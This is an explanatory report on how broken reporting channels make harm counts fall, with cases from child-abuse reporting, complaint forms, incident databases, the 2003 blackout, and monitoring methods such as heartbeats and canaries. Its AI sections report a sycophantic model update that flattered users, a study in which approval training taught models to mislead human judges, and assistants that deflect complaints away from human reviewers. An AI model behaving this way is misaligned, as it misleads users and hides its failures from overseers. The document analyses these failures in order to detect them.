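Some increases in the same data are as poor a measure of harm as the decreases. The REPORT Act, a US law of May 2024, required platforms to report child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which an adult contacts a child for sexual purposes. Trafficking referrals then rose by about 260% from the first half of 2024 to the second, with increases in 31 of the 32 countries that had enough cases to compare. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, trafficking reports rose by another 323% in 2025, and NCMEC believes the new figures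 more realistically reflect how much trafficking there had been all along.

The law can't be the whole explanation. Enticement and trafficking referrals became mandatory at the same time, but enticement referrals fell by about 9% in the half-year when trafficking referrals more than tripled. A new reporting duty therefore doesn't always raise the count.

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, but the increase came from a search unrelated to users' behaviour that year. Amazon checked its AI training data and filed more than 1.1 million reports of possible abuse images. These reports contained no information that could lead police to an offender or a victim. Without them, the total is about 20.2 million, slightly below 2024.

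A few companies can move the total this much because most send nothing. More than 2,000 have registered with the CyberTipline, and just over 300 submitted a report in 2025. Five companies supplied over three quarters of all the reports. Like a blank in a malaria report, the silence of the other 1,700 or so could mean that they had nothing to report or that they didn't report what they had.

### One gap in the law, two different results

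European privacy law forbids companies to monitor private messages without users' consent. Many platforms had been voluntarily scanning messages for abuse images before this ban first covered online messaging services in December 2020. Reports concerning EU countries then fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC (2026), and stayed low until the EU passed a temporary exception in 2021 allowing scanning again. Here, too, the count fell because platforms were scanning less, and it is hard to see why a privacy rule would have more than halved the abuse itself.

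The exception expired on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament voted against extending it. In June, the German federal police, the BKA, was still receiving more than 10,000 tips a month from NCMEC, although it had warned of a drastic decline. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, published these figures, obtained from the police and from a parliamentary question. The number of tips had fallen slightly, but the BKA said that such numbers often fluctuate and that it could find no concrete link to the change in the law.

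The most likely reason is that the companies didn't stop scanning. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would continue, and Meister reports that firms now relied on other legal grounds, such as the EU's Digital Services Act and their own terms of service. In 2020, by contrast, Facebook had switched off its scanning in the EU. A change in the law affects the number of reports only if it changes what people do, and in 2026 the largest reporters changed little.

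Encryption may also have mattered. By 2026 Meta could no longer read most Messenger conversations, so a ban on scanning could eliminate fewer reports. The two figures are not quite comparable, since one covers the whole EU and the other covers Germany for less than three months. The German figures are not enough to support Meister's conclusion that the exception was unnecessary, because companies that scan without a specific legal basis could stop at any time, for instance after losing a lawsuit.

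On 23 July 2026 the Council of the EU announced that it would restore the exception until April 2028. The new version leaves out end-to-end encrypted messages, so it can't bring back the reports that encryption removed.

Someone who dated the two gaps from the statutes and expected the same result in both would have been badly wrong about the second. A deployer would make a similar mistake by assuming that a new policy changed the complaint count because the dates line up, without checking whether staff or customers behaved differently.

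### Forms that people give up on

A channel can also lose reports when the software works, because the form is hard to find or tedious to complete. In October 2025 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram had broken the Digital Services Act in this way. It said Meta's process for flagging illegal content, including child abuse images and terrorist material, appeared to impose unnecessary steps on users. It also accused Meta of using "dark patterns", designs that confuse people or discourage them from continuing. Meta denied breaking the law and said it had changed its reporting options since the act came into force.

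The Commission's finding is preliminary, so the company can still answer it, and the Commission did not estimate how many reports the forms had deterred. An older German case gives a better idea of how large the effect could be. A law that took full effect in 2018 required large platforms to publish how many complaints about illegal content they received. For the first half of that year, Twitter counted about 265,000 items that users had flagged, YouTube about 215,000 and Facebook 1,704.

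This probably doesn't mean that Facebook had less than a hundredth as much illegal content. In 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined the company €2 million for publishing incomplete figures. The office argued that Facebook had hidden the form for complaints under the new law, that most users flagged content through the ordinary button instead, and that the company had left those complaints out. Facebook maintained that its figures complied with the law. The case involves both friction and a counting rule, and the published numbers don't show how much each contributed to the low count.

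Small obstacles add up quickly. In the invented case, suppose a redesign adds three screens to the complaint form and 16% of the customers who reach each one give up there. The share who finish is 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84, or 59%, so 100 complaints become 59. No single screen looks like a serious problem, and every submitted complaint still arrives.

Making complaints harder to file also changes which ones get filed. A customer who lost $500 will probably click through three more screens, but one who lost $5 may not. The average loss per complaint would then rise while the number of complaints falls, and the managers might think the assistant was making fewer but worse mistakes.

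### When the assistant handles the complaint

AI adds a problem the carmakers and platforms didn't have, because the system that causes the harm may also be the first to receive the complaint. A customer given a wrong answer about a refund will often complain in the same chat window. The assistant may apologise, repeat the wrong answer or offer a help page, and the customer may leave. Unless the assistant passes the complaint on, nobody else learns of it.

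Companies have a reason to like conversations that end without involving a human employee. Customer-service teams commonly measure the share of these conversations, called "deflection" or "containment", and that number improves whether the assistant solved the customer's problem or the customer gave up in frustration.

*Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (2023), a report on banks by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describes customers' complaints of going round in circles with chatbots that could not solve their problem and would not connect them to a person. It also warns that a chatbot may fail to recognise when a customer is disputing a charge, even though a dispute in some cases triggers legal duties for the bank. In such cases, the customer notices the harm and reports it, but the bank's channel never receives the report.

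Klarna, a Swedish payments company, shows how hard the resulting numbers are to interpret. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer-service chats, that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, and that repeat inquiries had dropped by 25%. Klarna took that drop as a sign that the assistant resolved problems more accurately. That may have been right, but customers who give up also stop inquiring. In 2025 its chief executive said that the company had put too much weight on cost and ended up with lower quality, and Klarna began to recruit more human agents. His remark doesn't prove that the 25% was misleading, but it does mean that Klarna had not detected the quality problem from its favourable service figures.

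When an assistant corrects its mistake and pays the refund, the customer is better off than with a form that takes a week, so not every complaint an assistant resolves is a failure of the channel. But the mistake still happened and might have cost another customer money. A company that wants its count to reflect the assistant's errors has to record the complaint before the assistant tries to resolve it.

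Suppose the company in the invented case puts the assistant in front of the complaint form, and the assistant settles or deflects 40% of complaints before they reach a reviewer. The count falls from 100 to 60. If the assistant remedied the loss in half of those 40 cases, 20 customers received help faster and 20 received none. The count would also be 60 if all 40 customers had been satisfied.

### Models that please users and serve them badly

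An assistant can also reduce complaints by making people content with bad answers. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people and endorsed their doubts. It could also fuel anger or encourage impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a sycophantic model update passed the company's checks. Among other changes, OpenAI had begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers, which the company thought had weakened another part of the training that kept flattery in check. Before the release, automated tests gave good results, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour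 felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update on the strength of the favourable results, a decision it later called wrong.

The ratings measured whether people liked an answer when they read it, which doesn't show whether the answer was good for them. People can like flattery that is bad for them, and someone whom the model has just encouraged to make a rash decision may well press thumbs-up. The rating buttons worked, but more ratings of the same kind would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

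Training on the ratings made them a less reliable check. Once a company rewards a model for good ratings, the model can earn them by helping people or by learning what makes people press the button. Complaints would become less reliable in the same way if the company in the invented case trained its assistant to minimise them. Some of the drop in complaints might come from better answers, and some from wrong answers that customers are less likely to question.

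Experimental evidence supports the second route. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to win human approval, then asked people to judge the answers within a few minutes. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People became 24 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer as correct in a reading test, and 18 points more likely in a programming test. The models were older and the judges were short of time, but customers of a refund service are unlikely to check answers more carefully than participants in an experiment.

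In the invented case, suppose such training raises the harm rate from 2 to 3 per 1,000 conversations and cuts the share of harms that customers notice from half to a fifth. Of the 3,000 harmful events, customers now notice 600 and report 120, and reviewers accept 60. Complaints have fallen by 40% even though harm has risen by half. Customers might well rate the assistant higher than before.

### What each failure leaves behind

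These causes act at different stages of the channel, and most would leave some sign other than a change in the total number of reports. The signs for late reports, bundling and encryption come from the cases above. The signs for abandoned forms and for the AI system are mostly predictions, because no deployer described here has published the data.

| Cause | Stage affected | Visible trace |
|---|---|---|
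| Software fault | Received | Old events in newly filed reports; earlier months revised upwards |
| Narrower counting rule | Counted | A drop on the date of the change, which disappears when old reports are recounted under the new rule |
| Bundling of duplicates | Counted | Fewer reports, but little change in the incidents listed inside them |
| Encryption or deleted logs | Noticed | A drop at one company or product, in step with the technical change |
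| Legal ban on scanning | Noticed | A drop in the countries concerned, but only if companies stop scanning |
| Difficult form | Reported | Many people open the form and few finish it; far fewer reports than at similar companies |
| Assistant deflects complaints | Received | Complaints in the chat logs that have no matching entry in the complaint system |
| Assistant pleases users with bad answers | Noticed | Steady or rising ratings while expert testers or outsiders find problems |

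## Which patterns in the reports themselves point to a broken channel?

Less harm and a broken channel can lower the number of complaints by the same amount, but they often remove different complaints. A deployer can look for many of these differences without collecting new data. It already has each complaint's date, topic and entry route, and it usually has records of how much people used the system and when staff made changes.

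### Are the latest figures complete?

A recent month's count may be low only because some of its reports haven't arrived yet. A customer may complain weeks after a conversation, when a bank statement shows that the promised refund never came. On a chart sorted by the date of the conversation, the latest months therefore look low at first and rise as more reports arrive. The description of *baselinenowcast*, a software package for disease statistics, warns that such delays "can create misleading impressions of declining trends."

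*Nowcasting* means estimating the final count for a recent period from the part that has already arrived. Insurers need to do this for accidents that have happened but haven't been claimed for yet. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) describes a common way to do it, the chain ladder method. The analyst uses past claims to calculate the factor by which an early count usually grows, then multiplies the latest count by that factor.

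Suppose the company in the invented case sorts its complaints by conversation date and receives nearly all of them by the end of the month after the conversation.

| Invented month of conversation | Complaints by the end of that month | Complaints by the end of the next month |
|---|---|---|
| Two months earlier | 57 | 96 |
| One month earlier | 63 | 104 |
| First month | 60 | 100 |
| Second month | 60 | not yet known |

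In the three completed months, the count of complaints grew from an early 180 to 300, a factor of 1.67. Multiplying the second month's early count of 60 by 1.67 gives an estimated total of 100, so there is no fall to explain. The managers had compared a finished month with an unfinished one. With numbers this small, the estimate could easily be off by 20 in either direction.

Nowcasting can't detect a broken channel, because it assumes that reports arrive as completely and as quickly as before. If a fault lost two fifths of the second month's complaints, only 36 would have arrived by the end of the month. Nowcasting would scale those up to an estimate of 60, which would look like a real improvement. It also leaves out harm that nobody ever reports, because analysts can measure delays only for events that someone eventually reported.

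Public data on AI incidents need much larger corrections for reporting delays. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies methods from disease surveillance to self-driving car and deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database. News reports about self-driving incidents appeared on average 170 days after the event. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day, but a few late discoveries raised the average to 17 days. The paper adjusts the last six months of the self-driving data and the last four of the deepfake data, multiplying the most recent deepfake month by up to five. At that multiplier, one extra incident adds five to the estimate, so the most recent figure is unreliable even after correction.

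### Dividing by the right kind of use

Once the counts are complete, the next step is to divide them by exposure. The invented assistant's total use was the same in both months, but people may have used it for different things. If refund conversations fell from 200,000 to 120,000 after the holidays and other conversations replaced them, refund complaints would fall by 40% even though neither the assistant nor the form had changed.

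The company should divide the number of refund complaints by the number of refund conversations. If that rate stays level, complaints fell because there were fewer refund conversations, rather than because of a change in the assistant or the form.

Mengesha and colleagues' estimates of chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm show how hard it can be to find the right denominator. They first estimated how many people in the United States used any chatbot in a given week, which rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and the researchers applied that share to every company and month. This method led them to estimate that relevant conversations had tripled to 12 million.

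They then estimated the share of these conversations that went wrong from OpenAI's tests of its own models, which implied about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. When they added up the months, the total number of harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million while the rate nearly halved, as described earlier.

The whole fall in the rate comes from OpenAI's figures about its own products. OpenAI ran those tests on "challenging" conversations, so the 60% failure rate for its older models probably overstates how often they failed in ordinary ones. ChatGPT's share of chatbot users shrank from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, and Google, whose Gemini came second, had published no comparable numbers. A growing part of the estimate therefore assumes that other companies' chatbots improved at the same rate as OpenAI's. The researchers' model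 gives a 31.6% probability that the data show no clear trend and a 9.8% probability that harm per conversation rose, but both figures depend on error margins that the researchers chose by judgement.

The yearly totals, which rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, also hide a rapid fall in the estimated number of harmful conversations by the end of 2025. The same inputs imply about 31,000 a week in January 2024 and 29,000 in December 2025, although the number of users had grown sevenfold. The average for 2025 was about 77,000 a week, so the number must have climbed steeply and then dropped when OpenAI released its newer models. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

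*Underwriting the Agent Economy* attempts a similar division of incidents by use for frontier AI as a whole. Its index of incidents, which combines database entries, lawsuits and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. Its index of use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by more than 80% over that period. The decline appeared in 44 of 45 versions of the calculation that left out one or two data sources.

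Leaving out sources gives good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one odd source, but it can't reveal a capture rate that is falling in all of them. To explain the whole decline, the capture rate would have had to fall to about a fifth of its 2023 level. That seems a lot for two years, though the paper suggests that underreporting is growing. The size of the decline also depends heavily on what the analyst divides by. In the only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports per ChatGPT message fell by just 12.5% from 2024 to 2025, and better detection may have kept that rate from falling further.

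### Do steady biases cancel?

A stable bias cancels when an analyst compares two periods. Mengesha and colleagues assume a "fixed measurement protocol" for this comparison, but the capture rate can change even under a fixed protocol. A company can keep the same form, rules and reviewers while its customers become worse at noticing errors or journalists lose interest in a type of story.

The argument is weakest for channels that catch little of the harm. In the invented case, a drop in the capture rate from 5% to 3% would explain the entire fall in complaints, and a drop from 5% to 4% would mean that harm fell by 25% rather than 40%. A channel that catches 90% of harm would have to drop to 54% to explain the same fall, and somebody would probably notice. Small absolute changes matter more when the capture rate is low because the calculation depends only on the ratio between the two rates.

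The self-harm estimates allow a rough test of the claim. Harmful conversations rose 1.7-fold between 2024 and 2025, but matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from 2 to 12. If the estimates are right, the share of harm recorded in the database rose about 3.5-fold, so the bias did not cancel out. Part of the jump came from the database accepting entries that weren't about individual people. Of the 12 entries, six concerned individuals, three were safety tests, and three were general stories about the problem. If we count only the entries about individuals, the share still rose about 1.8-fold, although numbers this small could differ by chance.

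A similar database run by the OECD had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed general stories and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The share of duplicates and general stories rose between the two years, so comparing the raw totals would overstate the growth in individual cases.

### Which complaints disappeared?

The managers in the invented case can learn more by splitting the 100 complaints and the 60 into groups. The table below does this in three ways and assumes that both months are complete.

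| Invented complaints | First month | Second month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 80 | 42 | −48% |
| Severe | 20 | 18 | −10% |
| Through the mobile app | 50 | 14 | −72% |
| Through the website | 40 | 37 | −8% |
| By phone | 10 | 9 | −10% |
| About refunds | 60 | 36 | −40% |
| About anything else | 40 | 24 | −40% |

If the assistant had become 40% less likely to make each kind of mistake, the company would expect about 48 minor complaints and 12 severe ones. It received 42 minor and 18 severe. A tedious complaint form could produce this pattern, because it mainly puts off customers with small losses.

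A real improvement can produce the same pattern if it affects only small mistakes. For example, if staff corrected the opening hours the assistant gives out, minor complaints would fall but severe ones would not. So the managers first have to work out which mistakes the latest changes could have prevented.

Chance could also explain the rise in the severe share from 20% to 30%. A shift at least that large would occur about one time in seven even if the underlying mix of complaints had stayed the same. Taken alone, a drop from 20 severe complaints to 18 is compatible with anything from severe harm halving to severe harm rising by 70%. These figures undermine a claim that the assistant became 40% safer, since the number of severe complaints barely changed, but they don't show that the form is broken.

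Construction offers better evidence that serious harm can be common even when few minor incidents are reported. Mendeloff and Gray (2020), in *Measuring Workplace Risks across States*, compared construction injury and death rates in 24 American states from 1996 to 2014. Employers report non-fatal injuries themselves, while a separate census counts deaths, which are much harder to overlook. States with low reported injury rates tended to have high death rates (correlation −0.37). Construction employers in Georgia reported half as many injuries per worker as those in Wisconsin, but their workers died at 2.5 times the rate.

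Mendeloff and Gray suspect that employers who suppress injury reports are often also less committed to safety. Compensation rules may also reduce reporting. In states where injured workers must wait seven days before they can claim, reported injury rates are 30% to 40% lower than in states where they wait three.

The mistake has affected policy. In 1999, opponents of a proposed federal law on safety programmes pointed out that California, Washington and Oregon already required such programmes and had above-average rates of injuries that led to missed work. But all three states had death rates well below average.

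The correlation is still weaker evidence than these examples suggest. With only 24 states, a correlation that size would arise by chance about one time in thirteen, although it was slightly stronger in each half of the period. The states with few reported injuries and many deaths also tended to be in the South, with lower wages and weaker unions, according to RAND's *States with Low Workplace Nonfatal Injury Rates Have High Fatality Rates* (2012), which summarises an earlier study. Poorer working conditions could cause both more deaths and less reporting.

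Mendeloff and Gray found an even stronger negative correlation among specialist contractors alone, which makes it less likely that differences in the type of building work explain part of the pattern. They had already excluded deaths from traffic accidents and violence. Their best argument is that the correlation would be near zero, not negative, if non-fatal injuries and deaths had unrelated causes.

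Aviation shows a similar pattern, though the evidence is much thinner. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang found in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000) that major American airlines with more non-fatal incidents had a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths between 1990 and 1996. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents and −0.34 for serious accidents. From the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled while passengers' risk of death fell by two-thirds.

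But fatal crashes are so rare that the negative correlations may be due to chance. The country's long-established national airlines had 15 accidents with passenger deaths from 1987 to 1996, and Barnett and Wang could not rule out that all of these airlines were equally safe. The data still support the weaker conclusion that an airline's count of minor incidents is a poor guide to its risk of passenger deaths.

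The invented company is in a worse position than either industry because it has no separate census of severe harm. Its severe complaints pass through the same form and reviewers as the minor ones, so the number of severe complaints could also stay steady if severe harm rose while the form lost some of the complaints about it.

Severity labels also need checking, because they may not measure the harm in question. Abraham and colleagues weighted self-driving incidents by severity and found a slight rise, while the unweighted count was flat. But the label they used rated national-security impact, and no incident got the top grade, even though the data included fatal crashes.

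### Where the fall happened

Complaints through the app fell by 72%, while those through the website and by phone hardly changed, which is the sharpest contrast in the table. If the same assistant answers customers everywhere and app use was steady, a better assistant should have reduced complaints on all three routes. The most likely explanation is a fault in the app's complaint form.

That fault could also explain the change in severity. Suppose customers who lose a lot of money usually phone or write through the website, so that most app complaints are minor. Losing the app complaints would then raise the share of serious ones. The managers should not count the severity mix and the entry routes as two independent signs of a broken channel, because one fault could produce both.

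A fall confined to one app, language or region can come from a successful fix or a broken channel. Comparing where reports fell with where each recent change could have had an effect helps tell the two apart. If the company had rewritten only the assistant's English instructions, a successful fix would reduce English complaints alone. A fall in every language after that rewrite would be suspicious, as would an English-only fall after a fix to all languages.

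Anyone who splits the data into enough groups will also find something odd by chance. At the usual threshold of one in twenty, a company that checks 20 languages should expect one false alarm. Abraham and colleagues tested whether 17 events, such as fatal crashes and new regulations, had changed the number of self-driving incidents. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of the events had a statistically significant effect. The managers should decide which groups to compare before they look, starting with those a recent change could have affected.

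### Complaints that the fix could not have touched

The managers may credit the fall to a specific improvement, such as a correction to the assistant's answers about refunds. They can test this with a *negative control*, a type of report that the improvement could not have affected. Correcting refund answers should not change the number of complaints about deliveries or passwords, which go through the same form and reviewers as refund complaints.

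In the table, refund complaints and all other complaints both fell by 40%. If the correction had caused the whole drop, refund complaints would have fallen from 60 to 20 and the others would have stayed at 40. Unlike the correction, a fault in the form can explain why complaints about passwords fell.

The control group can also help estimate how much a fix achieved when the channel changed at the same time. Suppose refund complaints had instead fallen from 60 to 24 and other complaints from 40 to 36:

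**(24 / 60) ÷ (36 / 40) = 0.4 ÷ 0.9 = 0.44**

The other complaints suggest that the channel now misses a tenth of what it used to catch. After allowing for that, refund harm fell by about 56%, slightly less than the 60% drop in refund complaints. This estimate holds only if the channel misses the same share of both types. The shares would differ if the form discourages people with small losses and refund complaints usually involve more money.

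The method has two weaknesses that matter for AI. When a company replaces the whole model, the answers change on every subject, so no type of complaint is a safe control. Also, a fall in refund complaints alone shows that something about refund conversations changed, but not that the answers got better. If the new refund answers are just as wrong but more convincing, fewer customers will notice the errors, and the control group will stay level as it would after a real improvement.

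### When the fall began

Monthly totals are too coarse to show what caused a break, but daily counts can help. Suppose all 14 app complaints in the invented second month came in the first eight days, and none after that. At the normal rate of 50 a month, the chance of even five days in a row without a complaint would be about 1 in 4,000. If the company released a new version of the app on the ninth day, the managers would have reason to check that release first. A gradual fall across all routes, from about three complaints a day to two, would be hard to date to within a week, so several changes in the log might explain it.

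Statisticians use *change-point detection* to find such breaks without deciding in advance where they are. The algorithm that Abraham and colleagues used cuts a series into segments and measures how far each point lies from the average of its segment. Every extra cut improves the fit, so the algorithm adds a penalty for each one and picks the set of cuts with the lowest total of distances and penalties. With a low penalty, it finds many breaks, some of which are noise, and with a high one it may miss real changes.

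The choice of penalty can move the date of a break enough to change how it is explained. A higher penalty put the main rise in deepfake risk in March 2022, and a lower one put it in January 2023. Abraham and colleagues preferred the earlier date because the same breaks appeared across a wider range of penalties, and they linked the rise to the release of the face-swapping programs Roop and FaceFusion. But both programs came out later in 2023, after both dates, so they can't have caused it. A company can make the same mistake when it searches its release log for something near a break.

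A sudden change in reports can be a sign that reporting changed rather than harm. *Asymmetric impact of the 2012 Occupational Health and Safety Law* measured a sudden jump in reported workplace injuries in Türkiye after the law, to 584 per 100,000 workers above the earlier trend. The rate had been 627 the year the law passed. A safety law is unlikely to have nearly doubled injuries at once, so better recording is the more plausible explanation. Suddenness is less informative for software, because a company can replace its assistant for every customer overnight. If complaints fall suddenly on the day of a model release, the new model may be a real improvement, or it may be just as inaccurate but more persuasive.

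A sudden fall in reports can reflect a real fall in incidents. After the self-driving company Cruise suspended its cars in October 2023, collision reports to California's regulator fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, because the cars were no longer on the road. Reports in the news-based AI Incident Database rose after the suspension because it attracted so much coverage. An algorithm can date both changes, but interpreting either one requires knowing about the suspension.

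### Why the models need people who know the system

Abraham and colleagues concluded that no model combining these corrections could be used to assess risk from incident data alone. They had hoped to classify each type of AI incident as spreading, stable or under control. To do this, they adjusted counts for delay, use and media attention, then looked for breaks and changes in level. But more than half the months in the self-driving data had no incidents, and when they applied the same classification to California's mandatory crash reports, the two sets of results agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

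Adjusting for exposure was also inconclusive. The number of self-driving incidents was flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to decline. But California's mileage data covered only four years and 39 incidents, and a decline of that size could easily be due to chance.

The researchers learned more by reading the reports and using what they knew about the industry. They left out Teslas, whose drivers had to supervise the car, and identified three turning points in California: the first incident involving a Waymo car in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023. These turning points reflect changes in how many self-driving cars were on the road, and those changes explain many of the rises and falls in the count better than a change in safety would.

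This shows that people who know the system can explain patterns that an algorithm only finds. It is weak evidence that a panel of experts would judge risk correctly, because the experts were the researchers themselves, who also had the mandatory records. They assumed that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so that changes in the count mostly reflect miles driven. With that assumption, they could not have discovered that a new software version had made the cars less safe. The managers in the invented case would make the same error if they assumed that each update improves the assistant and interpreted the fall in complaints accordingly.

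## How do heartbeats and canaries show that a channel still works?

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. One cause was an alarm system that had stopped working without the control room noticing. Operators at FirstEnergy, the local utility, relied on alarms to learn that a power line had failed, so they took the absence of alarms to mean that the lines were fine.

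*August 14th Blackout*, the official report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, found that the alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, and no alarm sounded. An operator first told the company's computer staff about the missing alarms at 15:42, almost an hour and a half after they stopped.

The main server had automatically paged the computer staff when it failed at 14:41, and so had the backup at 14:54, but the staff didn't tell the operators about the failures. At 15:08 they restarted the main server, and its startup checks showed every program running. They believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen.

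The silence also made the operators distrust people who had better information. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly failed. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the call as wrong or irrelevant. Managers who trust a falling complaint count could dismiss an angry customer's post in the same way.

### An alarm that is always on

FirstEnergy's system had no way to warn anyone that the alarms themselves had failed. Engineers now often solve this problem with a *heartbeat*, a signal sent at fixed intervals whose absence raises an alarm. A common version uses Prometheus, a free program for monitoring computers, and its companion Alertmanager, which sends Prometheus's alerts to staff. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts*, a training guide, describes how to set it up:

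1. Prometheus checks a rule that is always true. The usual rule is `vector(1)`, which returns the number 1 whatever is happening on the servers, so the alert is always on.
2. Alertmanager sends this alert to an outside service and repeats it every few minutes.
3. The outside service waits for the next alert, allowing a little extra time for delays.
4. If no alert arrives in time, the outside service contacts staff.

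A heartbeat of this kind is a better test than checking whether the programs are running, because the signal has to pass through them. FirstEnergy's startup checks tested only whether the programs were running. Suppose its alarm software had also sent a heartbeat every five minutes to an outside receiver that allowed one extra minute. The receiver would have raised an alarm by about 14:20, some 45 minutes before the first of the three lines failed. The operators would then have known that they needed to search many screens by hand, although having to do so might still have kept them from preventing the blackout.

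The receiver must not depend on the system it is checking. PromLabs gives the example of an organisation whose entire network loses its internet connection, which would also stop any warning sent from inside. FirstEnergy's backup server had this weakness because it took over the alarm program in its stalled state, and it failed 13 minutes later.

A heartbeat also needs a monitor that notifies someone when it stops. Yellowbrick's *Always Firing Alerts* explains that the company's database product includes an always-on alert but sends it to a "null receiver" to avoid unnecessary notifications. With that setting alone, nobody gets a message when the alert stops. Customers would have to connect it to an outside monitor. *Alertmanager Watchdog monitoring with Nagios passive checks* (Daems, 2020) recommends this for a similar alert in Red Hat's software.

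The receiver can also fail. *Prometheus Monitoring Safety Device (PromMSD)* (2023), which describes one such receiver, warns that the receiver keeps no lasting record and has to get a heartbeat before it can notice that one is missing. If it restarted during an outage, it would not send an alert. The simplest way to check a receiver is to stop the heartbeat on purpose and see whether anyone gets a call.

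### When the data stop arriving

A heartbeat tests whether alerts can get out, but not whether the data behind them is still arriving. A rule such as "warn us if more than 20 complaints arrive in a day" won't trigger if the complaint counter breaks, because there is no number to compare with 20. A *missing-data alert* warns staff when no new figure has arrived for a set time.

Such an alert would also have helped MISO, the regional grid coordinator, on the day of the blackout. MISO had software that estimated the condition of the grid every five minutes. An analyst switched off the automatic runs to fix a fault. He got a good result from a manual run at 13:00 but forgot to switch the automatic runs back on, and his colleagues didn't notice until about 14:40. A rule that raised an alarm after ten minutes without a new estimate would have caught the mistake more than an hour earlier.

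Frozen data are harder to catch than missing data. FirstEnergy's paper charts kept scrolling after the servers failed, but the pens drew a flat line at the last valid measurement, and the Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed. A missing-data alert should therefore check the age of the latest measurement as well as whether a number is there.

AI systems can lose data in a similar way. Microsoft's content filter screens the text that AI models receive and produce. According to its documentation, if the filter is down, the model's reply goes through unfiltered. The request still returns the usual code for success, and only an error message inside the response shows that the filter did not run. A deployer that counts flagged outputs would count none among these replies. If the filter failed on 40% of replies, flags would fall by about 40% with no change in the model. The deployer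 can avoid this mistake by counting the error messages and dividing flags by the number of replies that the filter checked.

### Following one complaint from the button to the dashboard

The company in the invented case could test its whole complaint channel with a *canary*, a marked artificial report. A test program opens the app as a customer would, asks the assistant about a refund, presses the report button and writes that the assistant gave the wrong deadline and that the mistake cost $40. The company then checks whether this complaint appears at each stage.

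| Stage | What should happen to the canary | Possible fault if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Report button | The app accepts the complaint and confirms it | The form is broken |
| Intake | The complaint appears in the database within minutes | The app has lost its connection to the database |
| Classifier | Software labels it as a refund complaint with a loss | The software mislabels complaints or discards them as spam |
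| Queue | It waits for a reviewer | A rule closes it automatically or sends it to the wrong team |
| Reviewer | A person reads it and accepts it | There is a backlog, or reviewers have changed their standard |
| Dashboard | The number of accepted canaries rises by one | The reporting software drops accepted complaints |

The company can use the last stage the canary reached to decide where to start looking for the fault. The result should also appear beside the complaint count that managers read. In 2003 the automatic pages reached computer staff, but the operators never heard about them.

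The company needs a way to identify its canaries later without the software or the reviewers treating them differently. It could give each one an ordinary complaint number and keep a separate list of those numbers. If the complaint itself said "TEST", a spam filter might delete it, and reviewers might approve it without reading it. Once a reviewer has decided, the system can look up the number in the list and close the case before anyone pays a refund or reports an incident to a regulator.

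Canaries should stay in the data until the final step, when the dashboard program subtracts them from the complaint count and shows them separately, for instance as "30 sent, 30 arrived". If the company removed them earlier, it would not be testing the later steps. If the program failed to subtract them, one canary a day would raise the second month's count from 60 to 90 and hide most of the fall. The company also has to leave canaries out of its conversation totals and any training data for the assistant.

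A single canary can miss a partial fault. If the form loses 40% of complaints at random, each canary has a 60% chance of arriving. The chance that six in a row arrive is 0.6⁶, or about 5%, so a company that sends one a day would probably discover the fault within a week.

That calculation fails if the fault affects only some customers. A canary sent from the newest phone will always arrive if the form breaks only on old ones. The company has to vary the device, language and entry route across its canaries. One route should be the chat window, since the assistant may deflect complaints made there.

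With three automated routes (app, website and chat) and five languages, sending one canary a day for each combination would produce 450 a month, more than four times the 100 real complaints. A reasonable compromise would be to send all 15 through the automated stages every day but let only one continue to a reviewer, so that each combination reaches a person every 15 days. Staff could test the phone line by calling it occasionally. The canaries should arrive at irregular times and in varied wording, or reviewers will learn to spot them and software that removes duplicates may delete them.

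### Sending a known-bad output through the flagging software

Flagged outputs need a different kind of canary, because software rather than a customer starts the process. The company could take a reply that its software has flagged before and staff judged harmful, such as one asking for a customer's bank card PIN. A test program would place this reply in a conversation that no customer can see, just before the point where the flagging software reads new replies. The software should flag it, the flag should reach the review queue, a reviewer should confirm it, and the dashboard should count it among the canaries.

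If no flag appears, the company needs to know whether the software checked the reply and classified it as harmless or never ran. The error message in Microsoft's filter lets the company tell the difference. The company should also send a harmless reply through the same path, because software that has begun to flag everything would pass a test that used only bad replies.

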